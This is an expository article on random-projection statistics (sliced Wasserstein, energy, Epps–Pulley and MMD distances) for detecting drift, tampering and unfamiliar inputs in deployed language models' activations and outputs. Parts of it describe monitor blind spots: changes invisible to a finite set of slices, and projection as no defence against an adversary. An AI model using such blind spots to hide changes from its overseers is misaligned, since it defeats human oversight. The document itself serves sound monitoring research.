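# Random projection statistics for monitoring shifts in model activations and outputs

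## What is being monitored, and why compare it through random projections?

A random projection statistic is a number that measures how much two collections of vectors differ, computed from each vector's position along one or more random directions. Such statistics suit data with so many measurements per item that comparing the collections directly works poorly. A neural network's internal states are data of this kind, and engineers and auditors can use random projections to monitor a network after its release. They hope to detect, without reading every output, changes in the network's inputs, changes to the network or the software around it, and individual inputs unlike any it has handled before.

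### What an observer can record

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model represents the token by a list of numbers, called the token's activation at that layer. A model of moderate size might have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to check that a provider runs the model it advertises, treats 4,096 as the low end for modern language models. At these sizes, a prompt of 500 tokens produces 16,000 activations, or about 65 million numbers, before the model generates any output.

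The model's operator can store any of these numbers, but an outside customer sees much less. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and samples the next token from those probabilities. Some providers return the logarithms of the largest probabilities along with the text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned between 5 and 20 of these log probabilities. Customers of the other endpoints get only the text, which is a coarse record because quite different activations can produce the same word.

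Activations and probabilities also vary when the model and input stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025, and the log probabilities fluctuated around their averages the whole time. This happens because the rounding error in a long sum depends on the order of addition, and on a busy server that order depends on which other requests share the hardware. Checking two records for exact equality is therefore no use in most deployments, and a monitor has to test whether they differ by more than the usual noise.

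### Drift, alteration and unfamiliar inputs

Drift is a change in the distribution of a deployed model's inputs. To look for it, an operator collects a reference sample of vectors while the model is working as intended, then compares it with a window, which is a batch of recent vectors. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) define the detector's task as deciding whether the latest *k* inputs, taken together, came from the old distribution.

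The prompts people send to language models change over time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) took prompts sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 and divided them into twelve successive periods, which it calls months. It then trained small open models on early months and tested them on later ones. On prompts from month 7, a model trained on months 0 to 3 lost 53 percent of head-to-head comparisons against the same base model trained on months 0 to 7, and tied 15 percent, with GPT-4o as the judge. This shows the advantage of fresher training data, but not that the older model's answers got worse in absolute terms. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), an early comparison of shift detectors for image classifiers, notes that distributions shift constantly in practice and that the changes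 are often benign, so a drift alarm is a reason to investigate rather than evidence of harm.

Drift can also be slow. One experiment in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) starts a medical model on medical questions and gradually mixes in queries from another field. Comparing each window with the previous one could miss such a change, which is a good reason to keep a fixed reference sample.

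Alteration is a change to the model or its serving software, whether malicious, mistaken or made to save money. For example, a provider might store the model's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16 and keep selling it under the original name. To check for alteration, an observer can often run the same input twice. In the scheme that Karvonen and colleagues propose, a verifier runs the tokens that the provider processed through a trusted copy of the model and compares its activations with the provider's at each position. Because the tokens are the same, the variety of human prompts, which makes drift hard to measure, doesn't affect the comparison. The remaining differences come from rounding noise and any alteration.

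Ordinary testing can miss alterations. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's coding product in March and April 2026: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short. Staff at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and their internal evaluations did not reproduce the problems. Where one measures also matters, because all three changes were in the product and not in the inference layer. A verifier who replayed the exact tokens that the model received would therefore have found matching activations. Sending the same user request through the whole product before and after the changes would have been more likely to reveal them.

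An unfamiliar input, also called out-of-distribution, is a single input unlike those in the reference sample. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to summarize news that receives a cooking recipe. The monitor scores how well the input's one vector fits the reference sample and flags the input if the score falls below a threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95 percent of known-good inputs pass. That convention is convenient for comparing methods but rather loose for a live service. With a million ordinary requests a day, it would flag 50,000 of them.

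A method that does well at one of these tasks can fail at another. Suppose a support chatbot has always received 5 percent of its questions in Spanish, and one week the share rises to 40 percent. A detector for unfamiliar inputs may flag nothing, because every question is of a familiar kind, yet the window differs sharply from the reference sample. Conversely, a single recipe among a thousand news articles is unfamiliar but barely changes the window's overall distribution. Bar-Shalom and colleagues found in experiments that single-input detectors that take little compute can miss changes in the population when applied to each member of a window.

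### The two-sample test

A window is usually compared with a reference sample using a two-sample test, which decides whether two samples could come from the same distribution. *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* (Tran and Schreuder, 2025) lays out the standard terms. The null hypothesis is that the two distributions are equal. The statistic is a number computed from the two samples that tends to be larger when the distributions differ. If it exceeds a threshold, the test rejects the null hypothesis and reports a change. The false alarm rate is the probability of reporting a change when there is none, and power is the probability of reporting a change that has occurred. Both are needed to judge a monitor, since one that never raises an alarm has a false alarm rate of zero but also zero power.

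Chauvin and colleagues test for changes in log probabilities by sending one short prompt ten times to the earlier version of a service and ten times to the later one. For each candidate token, they average the log probability over each set of ten responses and take the absolute difference between the two averages. The test statistic is the average of these differences over all the tokens. To set the threshold, they repeatedly shuffle the twenty responses into two arbitrary groups and see how large the statistic gets by chance.

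A threshold that suits a single test can be too lax for a monitor. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, an hourly test on an unchanged model produces about 438 false alarms a year. For this reason, *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) connects monitoring to change-point detection, which aims to raise an alarm soon after a change while limiting false alarms.

Thresholds and false alarms still apply to a single unfamiliar input, but there is no second sample to average over. Rabanser and colleagues note that the problem then becomes anomaly detection. A small difference that would be detectable across a thousand vectors can be undetectable in one.

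### Why 4,096 dimensions defeat a direct comparison

To compare two samples of a single measurement, one can draw a histogram of each and compare the bars. For vectors, one could divide the space into cells by cutting the range of each coordinate in half. Ten coordinates give 2^10, or 1,024, cells, so 10,000 vectors put about ten in each cell if they spread evenly. With 4,096 coordinates there are 2^4096 cells, a number with more than 1,200 digits. If the coordinates vary independently, practically every cell is empty and no two vectors share one. Histograms of two samples from the same distribution then overlap no more than those of samples from different distributions.

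The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance by which one must move the mass of one distribution to turn it into the other, so two samples can be close even if they share no cell. But it also suffers from the curse of dimensionality. The textbook *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) proves that the expected distance between a distribution on the unit cube and a sample of *n* points from it shrinks like n^(-1/2) in one dimension, but only like n^(-1/d) in *d* dimensions when *d* is at least 3, and that no better rate holds in general. At the slower rate, halving the error takes 2^d times as much data. For *d* = 4,096 and a million vectors, the factor n^(-1/d) is about 0.997, so the bound is only about 0.3% lower than for a single vector. In one dimension, a million points bring the corresponding factor down to 0.001.

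The figure of 4,096 probably overstates the problem. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) shows that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be much smaller than the number of coordinates. If activations lay on a 20-dimensional surface, the factor for a million vectors would be about one half, which is better but still poor.

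Slow convergence alone need not ruin a test, because one can set the threshold above the distance that chance produces. But Tran and Schreuder report that, as the sample grows, the smallest Wasserstein distance a test can reliably detect also shrinks at a rate with *d* in the denominator of the exponent. Rabanser and colleagues cite earlier work showing that kernel tests, which compare samples through the similarity of pairs of points, also lose power badly as the dimension grows.

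### From a vector to a single number

Projection reduces each activation vector to a single number, so that we can compare numbers instead of whole vectors. The number is the dot product of the activation with a slice, which is a vector θ of length 1. To compute it, we multiply matching coordinates and add the results. For example, if x = (3, 1, 2) and θ = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), the dot product is 2 + 1/3 + 4/3, or about 3.67. This is how far x extends along the line through θ. To get a random slice in 4,096 dimensions, we draw 4,096 numbers from a bell curve and divide each by the length of the vector they form.

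Each activation is now one number, so each sample is a list of numbers. Sorting both lists and comparing them rank by rank, smallest with smallest and median with median, gives the exact Wasserstein distance in one dimension. A single slice may miss the change, so one repeats the comparison over many slices and combines the results. Nguyen (2025), in *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport*, traces this approach to a 2011 computer graphics paper by Rabin, Peyré, Delon and Bernot, and credits its appeal to the closed-form solutions in one dimension and to fast statistical estimation. Projecting 10,000 activations onto 100 slices takes only about 4 billion multiplications, roughly half of what an 8-billion-parameter model needs to process one token.

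Averaging over slices also makes the convergence rate independent of the dimension *d*. Tran and Schreuder give a rate of n^(-1/2) for the sliced Wasserstein distance. Their result assumes independent observations, but neighbouring tokens in a conversation are dependent. *Dimension-free Convergence Rate in Sliced Wasserstein Distance for Empirical Measures* (2026) studies Markov processes, in which each observation depends on the one before. These rates describe only sampling error. Projection also shrinks the difference one is looking for, and may make it smaller than that error.

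Random slices need no training data or labels. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform worse when production traffic brings long contexts or conversations of many turns. A random slice isn't fitted to data, so it can't go out of date, but it also isn't tuned to the changes that matter. Any finite set of slices will also miss some changes. For example, one hundred slices in 4,096 dimensions leave 3,996 dimensions in which activations can move without changing any projected value. Rabanser and colleagues thought such blind spots were unlikely to matter for accidental shifts, and did not offer dimension reduction as a defence against an adversary.

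A statistic of this kind can be judged by three standards. The weakest is consistency, which means that for any fixed difference between the two distributions, power approaches 1 as the samples grow. A consistent test may still need more vectors than a service produces in a year. A harder standard is power at a realistic window size and a fixed false alarm rate. The third is behaviour in use, which includes the resources the monitor needs, the delay before an alarm, and false alarms from causes that theorems leave out. For example, if weekend users ask different questions from weekday users, a test that uses a reference sample collected on a Tuesday can correctly detect that difference and set off an alarm every Saturday.

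## How are sliced and projection-based distances computed?

For each slice, projection gives two lists of numbers, one from the reference sample and one from the window. The statistic depends on how we compare the two lists and combine the results across slices.

### Comparing two lists by sorting

If both lists contain n numbers, comparing them rank by rank means averaging the absolute differences between the sorted values:

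W₁ = (1/n) Σ |x₍ᵢ₎ − y₍ᵢ₎|, where x₍ᵢ₎ and y₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th smallest values.

This is the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance of order 1. For order p, we raise each difference to the power p, average the results, and take the p-th root. Order 2 therefore gives more weight to large movements.

Sorting both sets of points and pairing them in order minimizes the total distance moved, so no search is needed. If the points 0 and 2 have to move to 1 and 3, pairing them in order gives a total of 1 + 1 = 2, while sending 0 to 3 and 2 to 1 gives 3 + 1 = 4. Nguyen proves this by swapping crossed pairs like these until none remain, since no swap increases the total.

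A reference sample is usually larger than a window. If it has 10,000 values and the window has 1,000, each window value pairs with ten consecutive reference values. The general formula compares quantiles:

Wₚᵖ = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(t) − G⁻¹(t)|ᵖ dt,

where F⁻¹(t) is the value below which a fraction t of the first list lies, and G⁻¹(t) is the same for the second.

### Averaging over slices or taking the largest

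The sliced Wasserstein distance averages this quantity over every direction on the unit sphere. If P_θ and Q_θ are the two distributions after projection onto a slice θ, then

SWₚᵖ(P, Q) = average over θ of Wₚᵖ(P_θ, Q_θ).

There is usually no formula for the average, so in practice one draws L random slices and averages over those.

For a small example in the plane, let the reference sample be the points (0,0), (2,0) and (0,2), and let the window be the same points moved by (1,0). Three slices, chosen here for easy arithmetic, give these distances of order 1:

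| Slice | Reference, sorted | Window, sorted | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0, 0, 2 | 1, 1, 3 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0, 1.2, 1.6 | 0.6, 1.8, 2.2 | 0.6 |

The average is 0.53. We can also compute the exact value because every point moved by the same vector. A slice at angle φ to the movement gives a distance of |cos φ|, which averages 2/π, or about 0.64, over all directions.

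*Generative Sliced MMD Flows with Riesz Kernels* (Hertrich, Wald and colleagues, 2023) gives a constant for the same average in d dimensions. It amounts to dividing the length of the shift by √π Γ((d+1)/2) / Γ(d/2), where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. The divisor is π/2 in the plane and grows like √d. At d = 4,096 it is about 80, so a shift of length 1 has a sliced distance of about 0.0125. The shift may still be detectable, since the data also spread less along one slice than in the full space.

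Nguyen shows that with L random slices, the typical error in a sliced distance is the standard deviation of the result across slices divided by √L. In the planar example the standard deviation is 0.31, so 100 slices would give an error of about 0.03. For a pure shift in thousands of dimensions, the relative error is about 0.76/√L, or 8 percent with 100 slices, and it barely depends on the number of dimensions, d. Hertrich and colleagues prove that the error in the gradient of a sliced distance does grow with dimension, like √(d/L). This matters when training a network to reduce the distance, but not for monitoring, which needs only the distance itself.

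The max-sliced Wasserstein distance takes the largest value over all slices instead of the average. In the example it is 1, at the slice (1,0). *On sliced Cramér metrics* (2025) covers both the average and the maximum with one formula, which raises the distance on each slice to a power, averages the results, and takes the matching root. As the power goes to infinity, the result approaches the maximum. The average can also give some directions more weight than others. The maximum is still a proper metric, as *Generalized Sliced Distances for Probability Distributions* (2020) shows for a broad family of such distances.

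The maximum distance over all slices is much harder to compute than the average. In 4,096 dimensions, a shift of length 1 typically measures only about 0.04 along the best of 100 random slices, whereas the true maximum is 1. Finding the best direction therefore requires a search, for example by repeatedly turning the slice in whichever direction increases the distance, but the search can get stuck at a local maximum. Even when two samples come from the same distribution, the search finds the direction in which they happen to differ most, so the alarm threshold has to allow for that difference.

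### Energy distance and a version that tolerates outliers

Besides sorting two lists, we can compare them by the fraction of values at or below each threshold t, written F(t) for the first list and G(t) for the second. The Wasserstein distance of order 1 is the area between the curves F and G. Squaring the gap between them before integrating gives the squared Cramér distance, ∫ (F(t) − G(t))² dt.

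Averaged over all slices and multiplied by a constant that depends on d, the squared Cramér distance becomes the squared energy distance. Kim, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2018), in *Robust Multivariate Nonparametric Tests via Projection-Averaging*, credit this identity to Baringhaus and Franz. It is useful because the energy distance also has a formula without any slices:

E² = 2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖.

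Here X and X′ are independent draws from the reference distribution, Y and Y′ are independent draws from the window's distribution, ‖·‖ is ordinary length, and E before a term means its average. The statistic is large when points from different samples are farther apart than points from the same sample. In the planar example, averaging the distances between pairs gives E² = 0.81. The three slices have squared Cramér distances of 0.556, 0 and 0.244. Multiplying their average by π, the constant for the plane, gives an estimate of 0.84 for E².

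The energy distance exists only if the vectors have a finite average length, and a few extreme values can dominate it. If a fault changes the window's largest value on the slice (0.6, 0.8) from 2.2 to 2,200, the Wasserstein distance on that slice rises from 0.6 to 733, and the squared Cramér distance rises from 0.24 to 244.

Kim and colleagues avoid this by generalizing the Cramér–von Mises statistic, an older one-dimensional measure. It also squares the gap between F and G, but averages the squared gap over the observed data points instead of integrating it along the line. Only the order of the values matters, so moving the largest value from 2.2 to 2,200 doesn't change the statistic. Each squared gap lies between 0 and 1, so the average exists for any distribution, even a heavy-tailed one without finite moments.

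The average over all slices again has a closed form, this time in angles. Take one window vector Y and two reference vectors X₁ and X₂. On a given slice, the squared value of F at Y's position is the probability that both X₁ and X₂ project below Y. The directions for which this happens form a wedge of the sphere, and the wedge's share of the sphere is 1/2 − α/(2π), where α is the angle at Y between the lines to X₁ and X₂. Kim and colleagues expand the squared gap, apply this to each term and arrive at

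W² = 1/3 − (1/2π) E[angle at Y between X₁ and X₂] − (1/2π) E[angle at X between Y₁ and Y₂].

This holds when projected values have continuous distributions, so that ties do not occur. The formula correctly gives zero when the two distributions are equal. Three independent points then form a triangle whose angles add up to π, so by symmetry each angle averages π/3, and the formula becomes 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/6 = 0.

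Kim and colleagues show that their test keeps good power on data contaminated by outliers, while the energy test loses all of its power. But the same robustness means that if a serving fault moves one percent of activations far outside their normal range, the statistic is little larger than if they had moved just past the edge. An operator worried about such faults would do better with the energy or Wasserstein distance.

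### The Epps–Pulley statistic and SIGReg

The characteristic function of a list of numbers is the average of e^(itx) over the list, for each frequency t. Since e^(itx) is a point on the unit circle at angle tx, this amounts to winding the number line around a circle and finding the centre of mass of the wound-up data. Epps and Pulley proposed a normality test in 1983 that compares the characteristic function φ̂ of N observations with that of a bell curve:

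EP = N ∫ |φ̂(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt.

The weight w(t) is usually a bell curve too, so low frequencies count most.

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, average this statistic over slices to train image networks without labels. The network learns to produce similar output vectors, called embeddings, for different views of the same image. It could do this trivially by giving every image the same embedding. To prevent that, the training objective includes a penalty called SIGReg, which pushes the embeddings towards a standard Gaussian cloud:

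SIGReg = (1/L) Σ EP(projections of the embeddings onto slice ℓ), summed over ℓ = 1, …, L.

The published code uses 256 slices by default, draws new ones at every training step, and approximates the integral with 17 frequencies between −5 and 5.

Balestriero and LeCun rejected the Cramér–von Mises statistic and other tests based on sorting because sorting is hard to parallelize and does not have smooth gradients. They also rejected matching the mean, variance and a few higher moments, since different distributions can agree on any finite number of moments. A monitor doesn't need smooth gradients, but it does benefit from a statistic that is easy to compute across many machines. It would replace the Gaussian's characteristic function with that of the reference sample. Each server could then keep 256 × 17 = 4,352 running averages, and a central process could combine them without receiving any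 activations.

The operator should first divide the projections by their spread in the reference sample, because frequencies up to 5 suit projected values with a spread of about 1. If the values range over hundreds, they wind around the circle so many times that both averages are near zero at most frequencies, and the difference between them is mostly noise.

### Which sliced distances are kernel distances

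A kernel k(x, y) is a function that scores how similar two points are. For example, the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2) is 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity across them:

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y).

The sliced Epps–Pulley statistic is a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). *Expanding SPHERE-JEPA* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis et al., 2026) proves this in two steps, using the two-sample version of the statistic without the factor N.

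The first step uses Bochner's theorem, which implies that a kernel like the Gaussian is a weighted mixture of waves. On one slice, let U and V be the projected values from the two samples. The Gaussian kernel satisfies

exp(−(u − v)²/2) = ∫ e^(it(u−v)) w(t) dt,

where w is the standard bell curve. Now expand the squared difference |φ_U(t) − φ_V(t)|². It produces the average of e^(it(U−U′)), the average of e^(it(V−V′)), and two cross terms in U and V. Multiplying by w(t) and integrating turns each wave into a Gaussian kernel, so the whole expression becomes E k(U, U′) + E k(V, V′) − 2 E k(U, V). This is the squared MMD on that slice.

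The second step averages over slices. Each of the three terms is now an average over slices of an average over pairs of points. By Fubini's theorem, the order of averaging can change, because the Gaussian kernel never exceeds 1. If we average over slices first, each pair of points gets the similarity

k̄(x, y) = average over slices θ of exp(−(θ·x − θ·y)²/2).

The sliced Epps–Pulley statistic therefore equals the squared MMD with kernel k̄. The same holds for a finite number of slices, except that the kernel averages over only those slices.

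*KerJEPA* (Zimmermann, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact form of the averaged kernel for SIGReg and shows that it depends on the dimension d and falls off as a power of the distance, whereas the Gaussian kernel falls off exponentially. When d is large, the averaged kernel is close to 1/√(1 + r²/d) for points at distance r. At d = 4,096 and r = 64, it gives a similarity of 0.71, while the Gaussian kernel gives e^(−2048), which is effectively zero. The slow decay also makes the averaged kernel rather flat. Two independent vectors from the standard Gaussian, SIGReg's target distribution, are about √(2d) apart, so nearly every pair has a similarity close to 0.58. This is one reason to expect weak statistical power in high dimensions.

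When the kernel is known, one can compute the statistic from pairs of points and avoid the randomness of slices. Nicollier and colleagues tried this in training with batches of 256 images. Accuracy rose from 71.2 to 72.2 percent on the everyday photographs of ImageNet-100, and from 72.1 to 76.8 percent on the galaxy images of Galaxy10. The two objectives agree in the limit of infinitely many slices, so the comparison isolates the effect of slice noise. But it measures how much that noise harms gradients, and the effect on a monitor's power could be much smaller.

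Several other sliced distances are also MMDs. Hertrich and colleagues prove this for the energy distance, whose kernel is −‖x − y‖, and for versions that raise ‖x − y‖ to any power between 0 and 2. Kim and colleagues show that their Cramér–von Mises statistic is an MMD based on an angular distance. The energy distance is also closely related to the Epps–Pulley statistic. *The energy distance for ensemble and scenario reduction* (2020) writes it as a squared difference between characteristic functions, weighted by a power of the frequency. In one dimension the weight is proportional to 1/t², which has no scale to tune.

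Sliced Wasserstein distances are not MMDs. *Distribution Regression with Sliced Wasserstein Kernels* (Meunier, Pontil and Ciliberto, 2022) shows that the order-2 version is an ordinary straight-line distance once each distribution is represented by its quantile functions on all slices. An MMD is also a straight-line distance, but it represents a distribution by an average over its points, so an equal mixture of two distributions lies exactly halfway between them. With quantile functions, the mixture can lie elsewhere. If distribution P lies entirely at 0 and Q entirely at 1, their order-2 Wasserstein distance is 1. Turning P into an equal mixture of the two moves half the mass by 1, which gives a distance of √(1/2), or about 0.71, where an MMD would give half the distance from P to Q. Slicing multiplies both Wasserstein distances by the same factor, so their ratio is still about 0.71.

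The order-1 version is also not an MMD, but for a different reason. It sums absolute gaps between F and G, whereas an MMD sums squares. Max-sliced distances are generally not MMDs either, even when the distance on each slice is one, because the slice with the largest distance changes with the pair of distributions.

The distinction affects what a monitor has to store. An MMD uses averages over points, so running averages can summarize a sample of any size, as with the 4,352 numbers above. A sliced Wasserstein monitor needs the sorted values, or a good set of quantiles, for every slice. Keeping every value for 10,000 reference vectors and 100 slices means storing a million numbers, which is still modest.

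### Random Fourier features

Random Fourier features are another way to estimate an MMD without comparing pairs of points. The method draws random frequency vectors ω from a distribution that the kernel determines, averages e^(iω·x) over each sample, and compares the averages. Each feature projects x onto the random direction of ω, scales the result by ω's length, and takes its cosine and sine.

This method differs from sliced Epps–Pulley mainly in the lengths of the frequency vectors ω. For the Gaussian kernel above in 4,096 dimensions, nearly every ω has a length close to 64, while SIGReg uses frequencies no larger than 5 on each slice. When the directions are similar, the larger frequencies compare fine detail along each slice and the smaller ones compare broad shape.

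Another approach is to start from a kernel and find the one-dimensional function that reproduces it when averaged over slices. Rux, Hertrich and Neumayer (2025) develop algorithms for this in *Numerical Methods for Kernel Slicing* and note that slicing covers some kernels that random Fourier features cannot handle. In high dimensions, the one-dimensional function can be very narrow. For example, reproducing the kernel 1/√(1 + r²) in d dimensions requires the function (1 + t²)^(−d/2). At d = 4,096, this function falls to half its height by t = 0.018, so a small change in the slice can greatly change a pair's contribution.

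### Projecting once to several dimensions

One can also project each activation onto k random directions, keep the k numbers together as a short vector, and run a standard test on these vectors, rather than treating each slice separately. The two methods can give different results even when they use the same directions.

Suppose the reference sample is (0,0) and (1,1), the window is (0,1) and (1,0), and the directions are the two axes. On each axis both samples project to 0 and 1, so both one-dimensional distances are zero. The Wasserstein distance computed on the two coordinates together is 1. A diagonal slice would also reveal the change, at a distance of 0.71. Averaging over slices therefore needs enough directions to detect a change like this, though a joint test can detect it from how the existing projections relate to each other.

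As k grows, the joint test has the same problems that slicing was meant to solve. The Wasserstein distance needs very large samples, and MMD needs a kernel suited to the scale of the data. A small k avoids these problems but discards more of the shift. For example, a random projection from 4,096 dimensions to 64 keeps on average 1/64 of a shift's squared length, or about an eighth of its length.

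Other distances average or maximize over k-dimensional projections. *Inference for Projection-Based Wasserstein Distances on Finite Spaces* (Okano and Imaizumi, 2022) studies both kinds, which reduce to the sliced and max-sliced distances when k = 1. The maximized kind works well when two distributions differ only within a low-dimensional subspace, provided the search finds that subspace.

### What each method costs

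The table below is for two samples of n = 10,000 activations, each with d = 4,096 numbers. It assumes L = 100 slices, search steps or Fourier features, and k = 64 for the single projection. The last column is a rough count of arithmetic operations. Actual running times depend heavily on hardware.

| Method | Work grows like | Operations here |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance in full space | n³ log n | 10¹³ |
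| Cramér–von Mises from angles | n²d + n³ | 2 × 10¹² |
| Energy distance or MMD from all pairs | n²d | 8 × 10¹¹ |
| One projection to k dimensions, then MMD | k(nd + n²) | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Max-sliced Wasserstein, L search steps | L(nd + n log n) | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Sliced Wasserstein, energy or Cramér–von Mises | L(nd + n log n) | 8 × 10⁹ |
| Sliced Epps–Pulley, 17 frequencies | L(nd + 17n) | 8 × 10⁹ |
| MMD with random Fourier features | Lnd | 8 × 10⁹ |

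Projection accounts for almost all the computation in the sliced methods, and sorting for about 0.3 percent, so at these dimensions speed is no reason to prefer one sliced statistic over another. Tolerance of outliers and ease of combining results from many servers are better reasons.

Nicollier and colleagues point out that, in training, calculating the distance exactly from pairs of vectors takes less compute than slicing whenever the batch is smaller than the number of slices, which is 1,024 by default in the sliced methods they compare with. They only need pairs within the batch because their target distribution is known in advance. A monitor compares each window with a reference sample, so an exact calculation also has to pair every window vector with every reference vector.

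With slices, the monitor can project and sort the reference sample once and reuse the result. A new window of 1,000 activations then takes about 4 × 10⁸ multiplications on 100 slices, compared with 4 × 10¹⁰ for the exact energy distance. Reusing the stored projections requires keeping the same slices. Balestriero and LeCun found that as few as 16 slices, redrawn at every training step, could easily outperform thousands of fixed ones. To redraw slices, an operator has to keep the original reference vectors and project them again each time.

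## Do matching projections mean matching distributions?

A monitor that records only projected values can detect a change in the distribution of activations only if the change alters the distribution of projected values on at least one slice. Harald Cramér and Herman Wold proved in 1936 that if two distributions in d dimensions have the same projection onto every slice, they are the same distribution, so every change meets this condition.

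The proof extends the characteristic function from numbers to vectors. For a random vector X and a frequency vector ω, it is φ_X(ω) = E e^(iω·X), and two distributions with the same characteristic function are equal. We can write any ω as tθ, where t is its length and θ is a slice. Then

φ_X(tθ) = E e^(it(θ·X)),

and the right-hand side is the characteristic function of the projected value θ·X at frequency t. Each slice therefore supplies the values of φ_X along one line through the origin. If X and Y have the same projection onto every slice, φ_X and φ_Y agree on every such line, and so everywhere.

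A sliced distance averages over slices, so it can be zero only if the distance is zero on almost every slice, meaning all slices except a set with probability zero. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) notes this for the Wasserstein version. Characteristic functions are continuous, so two that agree on almost every line agree on all of them. The sliced and max-sliced Wasserstein distances are therefore zero only when the two distributions are equal.

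### When a small sliced distance hides a large difference

Two samples almost never have a sliced distance of exactly zero, so it would help if a small sliced distance implied a small Wasserstein distance in the full space. It does, but the bound is very weak when d is large. For distributions inside a ball of radius 1, Carlier, Figalli, Mérigot and Wang proved that

W₁ ≤ C · SW₁^(1/d) for d ≥ 3,

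where C depends on d, and that no larger exponent works. At d = 10, a sliced distance of 10⁻¹⁰ is compatible with a Wasserstein distance of about 0.1, up to the constant. For the max-sliced distance the exponent is 2/(d + 2), and Niles-Weed and Shkrob (2026), in *Nearly sharp comparison results for sliced and max-sliced Wasserstein distances*, proved that this too is the best possible.

The proof constructs two distributions from many thin discs facing in different directions. The distributions differ only in how the mass is arranged across the thickness of each disc. A slice shows that difference only if it is nearly perpendicular to the disc's face. Any given slice is nearly perpendicular to only a few discs, which hold a tiny share of the mass.

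There is no particular reason to expect ordinary drift to look like this. At the opposite extreme, a pure shift has a max-sliced distance equal to its full Wasserstein distance. But the guarantees for ordinary samples are also weak. For two samples of N points each in d dimensions, Niles-Weed and Shkrob quote a bound by Doss, Wu, Yang and Zhou in which the Wasserstein distance is at most √d · N² times the max-sliced distance. With 10,000 activations per sample and 4,096 dimensions, that factor is 6.4 billion.

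### What finitely many slices establish

The Cramér–Wold theorem uses every slice, but a computer can use only finitely many. For any finite set of slices, some pair of different distributions has identical projections on all of them. *Reconstructing discrete measures from projections. Consequences on the empirical Sliced Wasserstein Distance* (Tanguy, Flamary and Delon, 2023) gives an example in the plane, using a regular hexagon with corners at distance 1 from the centre, at angles of 0°, 60°, 120° and so on. The reference sample is the corners at 60°, 180° and 300°, and the window is the other three. On slices at 30°, 90° and 150°, both samples project to −0.87, 0 and 0.87, so any sliced distance computed from these slices is zero. The projections differ on a horizontal slice, where the reference projects to −1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the window to −0.5, −0.5 and 1.

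A finite set of projections can be enough if we know what family the distributions belong to. *A Cramér-Wold theorem for elliptical distributions* (2022) proves that projections onto any three distinct lines determine an elliptical distribution in the plane. Gaussians belong to this family. Their covariance matrix in the plane has three free numbers, and the variance along each line gives one linear equation for them, which is why three lines are needed. In 4,096 dimensions, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million free numbers. With fewer projections than that, the covariance of even Gaussian activations can change in a way that leaves every measured projection's distribution the same.

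Balestriero and LeCun assume the density is smooth so that they need fewer slices. For a distribution that matches the target exactly on M slices, they bound the average squared gap between the two characteristic functions on a new random slice by a quantity that shrinks like M^(−2α/(d−1)), where α is roughly the number of derivatives the density has. They conclude that a number of slices proportional to d is enough when α is large. At d = 4,096, however, doubling M halves the bound only if α is about 2,048, which is a strong assumption about a language model's activations.

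### One random direction

If two different distributions P and Q are fixed before a slice is drawn at random, and P satisfies a condition on its moments, that single slice separates them with probability one. *A sharp form of the Cramér–Wold theorem* (Cuesta-Albertos, Fraiman and Ransford, 2007) examines how many projections are needed to determine a distribution. Its result implies that, under these conditions, the slices on which P and Q have the same projection form a set of probability zero.

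Cholaquidis and Hernández-Banadik (2026), in *Weak convergence from projections along a positive-measure set of directions*, give a short proof of a closely related result. The m-th moment of the projected value, E(θ·X)^m, is a polynomial in the coordinates of θ, and so is the difference between the m-th moments under P and Q. This difference is either zero for every θ or zero only on a set of slices with probability zero. For m = 1, that set consists of the slices perpendicular to the difference in means. If P and Q have equal projections on a set of slices with positive probability, every difference polynomial must therefore be zero everywhere, so P and Q have the same moments of every order. The moment condition ensures that only one distribution has those moments, so P and Q are equal.

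A sufficient condition on the moments is Carleman's. For a single random number T, it is

Σ (E|T|^(2m))^(−1/(2m)) = ∞, summed over m = 1, 2, 3, …

The sum diverges when the high moments grow slowly enough. If |T| never exceeds R, every term is at least 1/R. For a Gaussian, the terms shrink like 1/√m, but their sum still diverges. For a standard lognormal variable, whose logarithm is Gaussian, the terms are e^(−m) and add up to about 0.58, so Carleman's condition fails. Other distributions have the same moments as the lognormal.

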